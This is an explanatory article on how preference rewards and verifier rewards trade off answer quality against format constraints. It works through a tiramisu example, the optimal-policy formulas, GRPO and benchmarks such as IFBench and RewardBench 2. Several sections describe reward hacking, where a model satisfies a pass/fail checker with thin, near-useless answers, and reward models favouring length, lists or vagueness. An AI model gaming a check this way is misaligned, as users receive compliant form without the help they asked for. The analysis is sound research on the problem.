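# How preference training and verifiable-constraint training shape which instructions a language model favors

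## Background: two demands in one prompt and the training that weighs them

People often want a large language model to give a good answer and to meet a requirement about its form, such as a word limit, a numbered list or a banned word. When the model does not do both, its training influences which one it favors. The two most important training signals here come from judgments about which of two responses is better and from small programs that check the form.

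Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, illustrate the problem with a prompt that asks for a tiramisu recipe and adds that no word may appear more than once. Imagine three responses. The first is a normal recipe, a page long, with quantities and numbered steps. A cook would be happy with it, but it breaks the rule as soon as "the" or "sugar" comes up again. The second reads, in full, "Tiramisu: delicious Italian dessert." No word repeats, and nobody could cook from it. The third goes like this:

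> Whisk four yolks with sugar until pale. Fold in mascarpone, then whipped cream. Dip ladyfingers briefly into cold espresso. Layer both, chill overnight, and dust with cocoa.

All 27 words are different, and someone who has made the dish before could cook from them. Most of the quantities and all of the explanations are missing.

The request is the task in the prompt, here the recipe. The constraint is a condition the response must also meet, here the ban on repeated words. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Constraint satisfaction is the share of responses that pass an automatic check of their constraints. Response quality is how well a response answers the request, ignoring the constraint. A second language model, the judge, usually scores it from 1 to 10. The normal recipe has high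 quality but fails the constraint, while the four-word response meets the constraint but has low quality.

How the third response scores depends on the judge. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions, which Yoon and colleagues reuse. The criteria include helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. (They also include how well the response conforms to the constraints, which is odd, since Pyatkin and colleagues remove the constraint from the prompt that the judge reads.) Because depth is a criterion, the 27-word recipe would probably lose points for being short, even though the constraint required it to be. A lower quality score under a constraint can therefore mean that the answer is bad or just that following the constraint unavoidably lowered the score, and the score alone doesn't show which.

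### Contradiction, tension and failure to combine

How much we can learn about a model from its failure to answer a question or follow a rule depends on whether the two demands were compatible.

Sometimes two demands in a prompt cannot both be met. For example, no response can have exactly 50 words in ten sentences of at least eight words each, because ten times eight is 80. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) uses the same calculation to reject such combinations when generating test prompts. Any response to such a prompt must break at least one demand, so it can show which demand the model favors but cannot show a lack of skill.

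The tiramisu prompt is milder. A response can meet both demands, but meeting one makes the other harder, even for a human writer. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several cognitive skills at once, includes a similar prompt, which is to explain the infinite monkey theorem in exactly 100 words at each of five levels, from child to expert. Pyatkin and colleagues give a more severe example, a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary of a text will almost never follow that pattern, so some loss of quality is acceptable, but it is hard to say how much.

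*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tests prompts that ban commas, colons, bullet lists or the word "the". A competent writer can explain inflation without commas and lose almost nothing. If a model's explanation loses much of its content under the ban, the model has failed to combine two compatible demands.

The borders between these cases depend on the model. A strong model may easily write the 27-word recipe when a small one cannot, so the same prompt can be a mild tension for the first and a practical impossibility for the second.

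### Where each reward enters

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue text but has little ability to recognize a request. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, receives an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

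Training after pretraining is called post-training, which Lambert divides into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, which gives it a basic ability to follow instructions. Preference training then uses comparisons between responses, and Lambert describes it as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. The last method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a program to compute the reward. In reinforcement learning generally, the model produces its own responses, each response gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely. Pretraining and SFT instead train the model to imitate text, without a reward.

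Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published this sequence in full in *Tülu 3*, with data and code, and many later studies start from their models. They used about 939,000 prompts for SFT, about 354,000 comparisons for preference training and about 30,000 prompts for RLVR. Half of the RLVR prompts had constraints on form, and the rest were mathematics problems. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more recent open model family trained in the same order of stages. It also includes models that went straight from pretraining to RLVR, one of them on constraint-following alone. These models help show the effect of verifiers without earlier preference training.

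The training stages overlap in content. Lambert and colleagues put about 30,000 constraint prompts into the SFT data and drew on more than 85,000 for preference training, so a Tülu 3 model is trained on many constraints before it receives any verifier-based rewards. Preference data also doesn't have to come from people. Much of Tülu 3's is synthetic, built by comparing the outputs of several language models.

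### From comparisons to a score

The classic form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out its steps. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to a prompt $x$, and a labeler picks the better one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. From many such picks, developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the numbers to the picks:

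$$p(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The labeler is expected to choose a response 50% of the time when the two scores are equal, about 73% of the time when that response leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until its score gaps fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

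For the tiramisu prompt, $x$ contains both the request and the constraint, and the reward model still outputs a single number. If the labeler prefers the page-long recipe to the 27-word one, the reward model learns to score the longer recipe higher. The preference data doesn't include the labeler's reason or whether the labeler noticed the repeated words.

Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model, which this literature calls the policy $\pi$, toward responses with high scores:

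$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

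Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling new responses during training. They show that the best policy for any reward $r$ under the leash satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains is a score that needs only the two models' probabilities: $s(y)$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes response $y$ than the reference policy does. This score can stand in for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss to minimize over a fixed set of pairs:

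$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

### From a check to an update

A verifier is a short program that returns pass or fail for one constraint. For the tiramisu rule it can be this short:

```python
import re
def only_unique_words(response):
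    words = re.findall(r"[a-z']+", response.lower())
    repeats = len(words) - len(set(words))
    return 1 if repeats == 0 else 0
```

The request is not among the inputs. The function returns 1 for the 27-word recipe, for the four-word non-answer, and for an empty response.

RLVR, as Lambert and colleagues define it, keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, but replaces the reward model with a verification function. In mathematics, that function compares the final answer with a known solution, so it tests whether the model did the task. For constraints on form, it tests only the form. Pyatkin and colleagues call training on such constraints IF-RLVR, where IF stands for instruction following. When a prompt has several constraints, they take a weighted sum of the verifier results. Yoon and colleagues take the plain average, so a response that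 meets two of three constraints earns a reward of two thirds.

Most of the recent studies turn these rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, PPO, needs a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes that estimate from the other responses to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, each receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes

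$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token of response $i$ gets the value $A_i$. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive values and lowers the probability of the rest. It also limits how much one step can change these probabilities.

If two of eight responses to the tiramisu prompt pass the verifier, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing response gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The two passing responses get the same score even if one is the 27-word recipe and the other is the four-word non-answer. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference from the mean is zero, and the prompt contributes only the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

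Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A model that learned to answer every recipe request with four words, none repeated, would be a clear example.

The source of the training signal and the algorithm that applies it are separate choices, though the usual labels combine them. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a reward model's scores. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR with PPO. Pyatkin and colleagues used verifiers to build DPO pairs, pairing a response that met every constraint with one that missed at least one. A difference between a "DPO model" and an "RLVR model" may therefore come from the signal, the algorithm, the prompts or the extra training.

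### The instruments: IFEval, IFBench and IFTrain

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the benchmark IFEval from 25 types of constraint that a simple program can check, including word and paragraph counts, required and forbidden keywords, all-lowercase text, JSON output and a ban on commas. Each of the 541 prompts contains one or more constraints. Zhou and colleagues added one to three random constraints to a base task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited every prompt by hand.

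Zhou and colleagues report both strict and loose scores. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also checks versions made by removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic type, the first line, or the last line, alone and in every combination. Only one of the eight versions, including the original, has to pass. This allows for an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but they warn that a response of the wrong length can pass because the check dropped a line. Prompt-level scores count a response only if it meets all its constraints, while instruction-level scores count each constraint separately.

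Many developers later trained toward the 25 types, and Pyatkin and colleagues made IFBench to test constraints that models had not practiced. It has 58 new types in seven categories (count, ratio, words, sentence, format, custom and copy) and 300 prompts, most of which attach one or two constraints to a real user's message from the WildChat collection. Examples include two declarative sentences for every question, or only words whose length is a prime number. Strict and loose scoring work much as in IFEval, and models score far lower. Yoon and colleagues use the loose prompt-level score on IFBench as their measure of constraint satisfaction. (Peng and colleagues gave the name IFBench to a different benchmark, which tests reward models.)

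Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples by hand to exclude prompts where a model could not fulfill both the request and the constraint. A few of their constraint types still cancel the request, such as "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests". A judge who scores the response against the request alone will mark it down for doing what the user wanted. These types are a small part of the list, but they lower the quality scores of the most obedient models.

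IFTrain, the companion training set, adds 29 constraint types with verifiers, including the rule against repeated words. Pyatkin and colleagues combine these with the IFEval types and append them at random to ordinary prompts. They keep a list of constraints that contradict one another, but it does not cover conflicts between a constraint and the request. One prompt they print combines a word problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices with requirements to write at least 972 words, use "interview" five times, and include the keywords "physical" and "shoulder".

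### The question and the evidence

Does training on preferences move a model toward giving the full recipe, and does training on verifiers move it toward avoiding repeated words? What happens when developers use both?

The reward formulas allow predictions only about what a thorough optimizer would do. Testing reward models directly on pairs like the tiramisu responses shows what the preference signal favors before any language model has learned from it. The best evidence about cause comes from training runs that start from one checkpoint and change only the reward. Such runs are expensive, and the ones by Yoon and colleagues use models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest systems. Comparisons of released models cover the systems that people use, but those systems differ in data, size and much else besides the reward. Behavioral tests, such as prompts with contradictory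 demands, can establish which demand a finished model drops, but not which stage of training produced that behavior.

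## What the reward formulas predict

RLHF and RLVR both maximize a reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The optimal policy for this kind of objective has an exact formula, which we can use to compute what each reward would produce if training worked perfectly. This lets us separate the effect of the reward from anything specific to a particular training run.

### The best policy for a given reward

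Rafailov and colleagues give the solution as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

As in the RLHF objective, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and the prompt $x$ includes any constraint. $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses $y$, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result, $\pi^*$, is the optimal policy. (The DPO score is this equation solved for $r$.)

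The proof starts from the objective, which is the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives $-\beta\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$, where the denominator equals $Z\pi^*$. So the objective equals $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The $\beta\log Z$ term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

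The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it as an update of beliefs in which the reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

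Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;\exp\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Differences in reward therefore change the odds exponentially. If $\beta$ is 0.25, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds over another by $e^4$, or about 55. If two responses earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference policy.

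### Three responses under three rewards

The numbers in this example are invented. A model receives a request with a constraint. 80% of the time it gives a full answer that breaks the constraint, 18% of the time a thin answer that complies, and 2% of the time a full answer that complies. $\beta$ is 0.25.

The first reward comes from a reward model that scores only how well a response answers the request, regardless of the constraint. It gives 1.0 to both full answers and 0.3 to the thin one. The second comes from a verifier, which gives 0 to the response that breaks the constraint and 1 to the other two. The third reward is the sum of the first two.

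| Policy | Full answer, breaks constraint | Thin answer, complies | Full answer, complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Optimum for the reward model (1.0, 0.3, 1.0) | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| Optimum for the verifier (0, 1, 1) | 7% | 84% | 9% |
| Optimum for the sum (1.0, 1.3, 2.0) | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The verifier row comes from multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/0.25)$. The response that breaks the constraint keeps its weight of 0.80, since $e^0$ is 1. The thin answer gets 0.18 × 54.6 = 9.83, and the full compliant answer gets 0.02 × 54.6 = 1.09. The three weights add up to 11.72, and dividing by that total gives 7%, 84% and 9%.

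The reward model lowers compliance from 20% to about 4% because it penalizes thin answers, and most of the compliant answers were thin. The verifier raises compliance to 93% but lowers the share of full answers from 82% to 16%. Neither reward penalizes the property it reduces, but compliance and fullness rarely occur together in the language model's responses, so rewarding one reduces the other.

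The verifier raises the frequency of the best response from 2% to 9%. It raises the frequency of thin compliant answers by the same factor, and these were nine times as common to begin with, so they account for nine tenths of the gain in compliance.

### What a pass/fail reward leaves alone

A weaker penalty doesn't change this. As $\beta$ approaches zero in the example, the verifier's optimum approaches 0%, 90% and 10%. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, with a pass/fail reward and a shrinking penalty, the optimum converges to the reference policy with every failing response removed and the rest scaled up. He calls this the filtered model. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering $\beta$ doesn't make a rare good response more likely relative to a common one with the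 same reward.

Whether this is a defect depends on the goal. Korbak and colleagues present it as an advantage, using the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but should otherwise behave normally. Filtering out the curses preserves the relative probabilities of all other responses, which is what a developer would want. For constraints on form, it is a problem only if the reference model's compliant answers are mostly bad.

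The full compliant answer would need a reward lead of $\beta\ln 9$, about 0.55 points, to become as likely as the thin one. Under the summed reward, in the last row of the table, its lead is 0.7, so it becomes more likely than the thin answer. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction that adds reward to rare good responses until they are as likely as common ones. If only a verifier identifies the good responses, this correction would bring the thin and the full compliant answer to about 48% each. Making the full answer more likely than the thin one would require some signal about content.

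GRPO departs from the standard formula in two ways, but neither affects the ratio. First, it divides rewards by their standard deviation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) finds that the optimal policy with this division is the reference policy times a factor that depends only on whether the response passes. In the example, the standard deviation at a 20% pass rate is 0.4, so the one-point gap between passing and failing becomes 2.5 points. If the first round of training reached its optimum exactly, the model would already pass 99.98% of the time.

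The second departure is in the penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO's usual penalty has a different gradient from the KL divergence it is meant to estimate. Training settles where each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $1/(1-A/\beta)$ instead of an exponential factor, where $A$ is the response's expected advantage. In the example, this gives a pass rate of about 96% for large groups. Under either analysis, 90% of the compliant answers are still thin and 10% are full.

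### How training can widen the gap

The 9 to 1 ratio holds at the exact optimum, and real training may do worse. Without a KL penalty, the objective has no unique optimum, because a policy that always gives the same thin answer earns the full verifier reward, and so does one that always gives the full compliant answer. The instruction-following runs in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are one example, with Python verifiers and a KL coefficient of 0.00.

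Which of the equally good policies training reaches then depends on the path. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a simplified learner that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. For outcomes $i$ and $j$ they find

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

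where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its reward minus the average reward. With equal rewards, the more common outcome still gets the larger update, because its probability multiplies the signal. At the start of the three-response example, both compliant answers have an advantage of 0.8. The update is 0.144 for the thin one and 0.016 for the full one. Following the equation until 93% of responses pass, the ratio between them grows from 9 to 1 to about 60 to 1. The full compliant answer ends at about 1.5%, less than it had before training.

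A language model differs from this learner because it writes token by token and uses the same parameters for all responses, so an update that favors one compliant answer can also make others more likely. A KL penalty would pull the ratio back toward 9 to 1 if training went on long enough. The calculation shows only that equal rewards don't guarantee equal treatment during training.

Dymetman gives a different reason to expect narrowing. A real network usually cannot represent the filtered model exactly, so training has to choose among imperfect policies. In his toy case with five outputs, three of them valid, one policy puts 93% of its probability on valid outputs and nearly reproduces the filtered mix. Another puts 98% on valid outputs but gives 88% to a single one. When $\beta$ is small enough, the objective favors the second because the gain in validity outweighs everything else. For the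 rule against repeated words, this would plausibly favor short answers. Every extra word is another chance to repeat one, so a model that makes occasional mistakes can raise its pass rate by writing less. A minimum word count would instead favor longer answers.

Narrowing of this general kind occurs in practice, at least on reasoning tasks. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from two families with GRPO and related methods. Accuracy rose, then dropped abruptly as the models lost all but one way of solving problems. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this. They also prove that a fixed penalty fails whenever one strategy's reward lead is large enough relative to $\beta$. The proof doesn't cover a thin and a full answer that both pass, because both earn the same reward. Their experiments are on mathematics, science and code, where a correct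 final answer at least shows that the model did the task.

### The term the verifier omits

Yoon and colleagues describe the problem in terms of probabilities instead of rewards. From here on, let $x$ be the request alone and $c$ the constraint. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y\mid x,c) = \log p(c\mid y,x) + \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(c\mid x)$$

The left side is the probability of $y$ given the request and the constraint. The first term on the right is the probability that $y$ meets the constraint. The second is the probability of $y$ given the request alone. The last is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

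In this account, the verifier reward stands in for the first term, and IF-RLVR has no reward for the second. IF-RLVR therefore doesn't penalize a response for being something nobody would say to the bare request, such as "Tiramisu: delicious Italian dessert." when the user wants a recipe.

The KL penalty does not fill the gap, because it keeps the policy close to the reference model's behavior on the whole prompt, constraint included. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when the model in the example sees only the request, it writes a full answer that breaks the constraint 97% of the time, a full answer that complies 2% of the time, and a thin answer that complies 1% of the time. Using Bayes' rule to condition on compliance removes the first group and leaves two full answers for every thin one. When the same model sees the constraint, it writes nine thin compliant answers for every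 full one. A penalty tied to that behavior preserves the nine-to-one ratio, whereas the second term of the decomposition would correct it.

Using the decomposition directly as a reward raises some difficulties. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a four-word reply can easily be more probable than any particular page-long recipe. The second term, taken literally, can therefore favor short answers. Yoon and colleagues use the average log-probability per token, which removes most of this effect but departs from Bayes' rule. Predictable text, such as a repeated phrase, is also not always good text. Their reward, CALIF, therefore uses the likelihood only within limits.

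Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had earlier used Bayes' rule to work out how to combine several rewards. If the goal is a response that is good in every respect, and the judgments are independent, the right reward is the sum of the log-probabilities that it is good in each. Adding raw reward-model scores instead lets strength in one respect make up for weakness in another. In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each of two properties, while another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same total, but the log-probabilities favor the first response, which is about 1.8 times as likely to beat the reference on both properties.

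The sum in the table still leaves 32% of the probability on the full answer that breaks the constraint, because a point for quality makes up for most of the missing verifier point. If a failed check ruled a response out, the same reward-model scores would give about 35% to the thin compliant answer and 65% to the full compliant one. So even in theory, the effect of combining the signals depends on how one combines them, before GRPO rescales the blended rewards.

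### What the formula leaves open

Actual training stops far from the optimum. Yoon and colleagues varied $\beta$ while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on verifier rewards. At $\beta = 0.05$, the formula multiplies the odds of a passing response by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so a model at the optimum would almost always comply. Constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%. IFBench uses constraint types that the model did not train on, so some of the shortfall may come from a failure to generalize rather than from stopping short of the optimum, and the figures don't separate the two. Either way, one cannot predict a model's compliance rate by putting the developer's $\beta$ into the formula.

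Another of their results tests the 9 to 1 lesson more directly. If training only scaled up the compliant answers a model already gave, average quality should not change on prompts where the model passed both before and after training. Instead, it fell by an average of 1.26 points on the 10-point scale across five model configurations. Although the same caveat about new constraint types applies, the drop suggests that training made the compliant answers themselves worse, as the arguments about narrowing would predict, rather than only making the thin ones more frequent.

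The prediction also depends heavily on what the model could do beforehand. A stronger model might have reference probabilities of 0.60 for the full answer that breaks the constraint, 0.05 for the thin compliant answer and 0.35 for the full compliant one. The same verifier and the same $\beta$ then give about 3%, 12% and 85%. Verifier rewards amplify whatever mix of compliant answers the model already produces, with no built-in bias toward thin ones.

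Before reinforcement learning, many models can meet constraints that they usually miss. *VerIF* (2025) tested two models that had been through only supervised fine-tuning, and they solved over 20% more IFEval prompts with 64 tries than with one. IFEval doesn't check the quality of responses, so this result shows only that the models could produce compliant ones. Training can reinforce a rare response only if it appears in the samples. If each response has a 2% chance of being a full compliant answer, 85% of groups of eight contain no such answer, while about 80% contain at least one thin compliant answer.

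The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the reward model ignores the constraint. A labeler who asked for no repeated words may well notice a repeated word, and a reward model trained on such choices would learn some penalty for it. Suppose the penalty is half a point, so that the full answer that breaks the constraint scores 0.5 instead of 1.0. The optimum becomes 78%, 8% and 14%. Overall compliance is then 22%, compared with 93% under the verifier alone, but the full compliant answer is more common than under the verifier. The penalty would have to reach about 0.92 points for half of the full answers to comply. The size of the penalty in real reward models has to be measured.

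## Tests of reward models and judges: what the preference signal pays for

Researchers test a reward model by giving it two or more responses to the same prompt and recording which one scores highest. They test language models that serve as judges in much the same way. Some of these tests show what raises a response's score, mainly length and formatting, and others show how much violating a constraint lowers it.

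### Length

The simplest way to measure length bias is to score many responses and compute the correlation between reward and length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation across 4,000 responses. Researchers often use the Pearson coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a flexible curve. In that paper's reward model, the score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off and in some cases fell slightly. The coefficient therefore depends on how long the sampled responses are. If the same curve holds for recipes, the 27-word tiramisu answer lies on the steep part, where each extra word raises the score the most.

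Reward models can also be tested on pairs of responses that people have already compared. On such pairs, a reward model that Zhao and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the human choice 81% of the time when people had chosen the longer response, but only 57% when they had chosen the shorter one. For a reward model built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%, so it did no better than chance when people had chosen the shorter response. People chose the longer response in 58% of pairs.

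Part of this bias may come from the labelers. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw a causal diagram in which length affects the label directly, apart from any effect it has on quality. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove that effect. They want the reward model to have counterfactual invariance, meaning that a response would get the same score if it were longer or shorter but otherwise unchanged. They train toward a weaker condition, that scores have similar distributions in every length band, because it is hard to produce pairs of responses that differ only in length.

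The learning process may add to the length bias. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracks reward models during training and finds that they give the two responses in most pairs nearly the same score. Their confident predictions tend to favor the longer response, as do most of their confident errors. Length is easy to detect, so a model that learns deeper features poorly can rely on it instead.

But longer answers are sometimes better. Forcing scores to be equal in every length band would make a reward model ignore some of what makes the full tiramisu recipe useful. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and that some prompts ask for them, and they leave open whether the correlation between length and score should be zero.

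A fairer test holds the content fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used grade-school mathematics problems, where an answer can be lengthened without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, they generated an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (both under 200 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often with and without padding. None of the five they tested did. An older model, built on DeBERTa, performed at chance on the unpadded pairs but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove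 the preference for verbosity.

So we can no longer assume that a reward model favors length itself. But a reward model that gives a lower score to a padded solution may still score the full recipe above the 27-word one, because the full recipe has more content.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested other features with pairs of rewritten responses. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, for example by turning prose into a numbered list. It then rewrote the result to undo that change, so that side effects of rewriting would be similar in both versions. Four reward models and three language-model judges compared the two versions, and people compared 100 pairs for each feature.

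The reward models favored the list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. People mostly preferred the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of the list pairs. Labelers showed the same tendency in the models' training data, where they chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.64 points. A reward model that learned exactly this lead would rank the list first every time if nothing else differed, so a high win rate for lists doesn't show that the model exaggerates the human preference.

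Jargon and vagueness are clearer cases, because the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. In this test, a vague response makes many broad claims, while the other version makes a few specific ones. A reward model may therefore sometimes score a response as a full answer when it only appears to cover the question.

Other tests set style against quality. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six reward models on the chat questions in RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard setting does this. The models chose the better response in 73% to 83% of pairs in the normal setting but only 20% to 35% in the hard one, below the 50% that guessing would give. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a similar test built from user votes. It keeps only pairs in which people preferred the clearly shorter response and the longer one had at least as much Markdown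 formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text can also raise a score.

These biases matter because many constraints regulate the same features. When a user bans bullet lists, a compliant response is at a disadvantage against one that presents the same content in bullets. When a user requires a list, the same bias helps the compliant response, though not because it followed the instruction.

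### The cost of a violation in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes Precise IF, a set of 160 prompts that tests how reward models treat a violation itself. Each prompt combines a real user's message with a constraint from the IFBench taxonomy. The reward model scores four responses, one that passes the verifier and three that fail, and succeeds only if it scores the compliant response highest. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. In one example, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The failing responses give nearly the same explanation as the compliant one, but some of their sentences lack an emoji.

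All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, which keeps their quality roughly equal. This matters because, as Malik and colleagues explain, the task has two objectives, and it is unclear in advance whether a poor response that meets the constraint is better than a good one that misses it. They also dropped the strictest word-level constraints, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, because complying with them lowered quality too much. They checked by hand that compliance had not damaged the remaining responses.

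When responses are equal in quality, a reward model that deducts even slightly for a violation should rank the compliant one first. The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, did so for 66.3% of the prompts. The other conventional reward models near the top of the leaderboard did so for between 35% and 51%.

The same models are much better at recognizing whether a response addresses the request. In the benchmark's Focus section, three of the four responses answer a slightly different question. The Skywork model scored 98.4% on Focus. A 70-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 86.5% on Focus and 41.9% on Precise IF. Focus is probably the easier test, since an off-topic answer differs from a good one by much more than a few emojis, but the gap still suggests that these scores reflect whether a response answers the request far more reliably than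 whether it follows the constraint.

Neither a larger model nor the available preference data closed the gap. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family, trained on the same data, scored 44.4% on Precise IF, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter model. The Tülu 3 preference data include many prompts with constraints, yet the best reward models trained on those data alone scored only 32% to 45%, depending on the model they started from.

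### IF-RewardBench

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with more complicated prompts. It has 842 instructions with about five constraints each. Some are multi-turn conversations, and some include a system prompt, which gives standing instructions that take priority over the user's. For each instruction, one language model wrote eight responses, and people or scripts checked each response against every constraint.

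Wen and colleagues counted one response as better than another only if it met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. They therefore didn't have to decide whether, say, a word limit matters more than a required keyword. They also removed pairs in which the responses differed greatly in writing quality or style. The better response is the longer one in 49% of the remaining pairs, so a preference for length gives no advantage.

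Each judge's score is Kendall's correlation between its ranking and the correct one. The correlation is 1 when every pair is in the right order, 0 when the order is no better than chance, and −1 when every pair is reversed. Without ties, a correlation of 0.6 means the judge orders 80% of pairs correctly.

Each of the 22 judges took one or both of two tests. In the first, the judge receives a checklist of the constraints and marks each one as met or violated. The response's score is the share marked as met. In the second, the judge has no checklist and scores or compares whole responses. Dedicated reward models can take only the second test.

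| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
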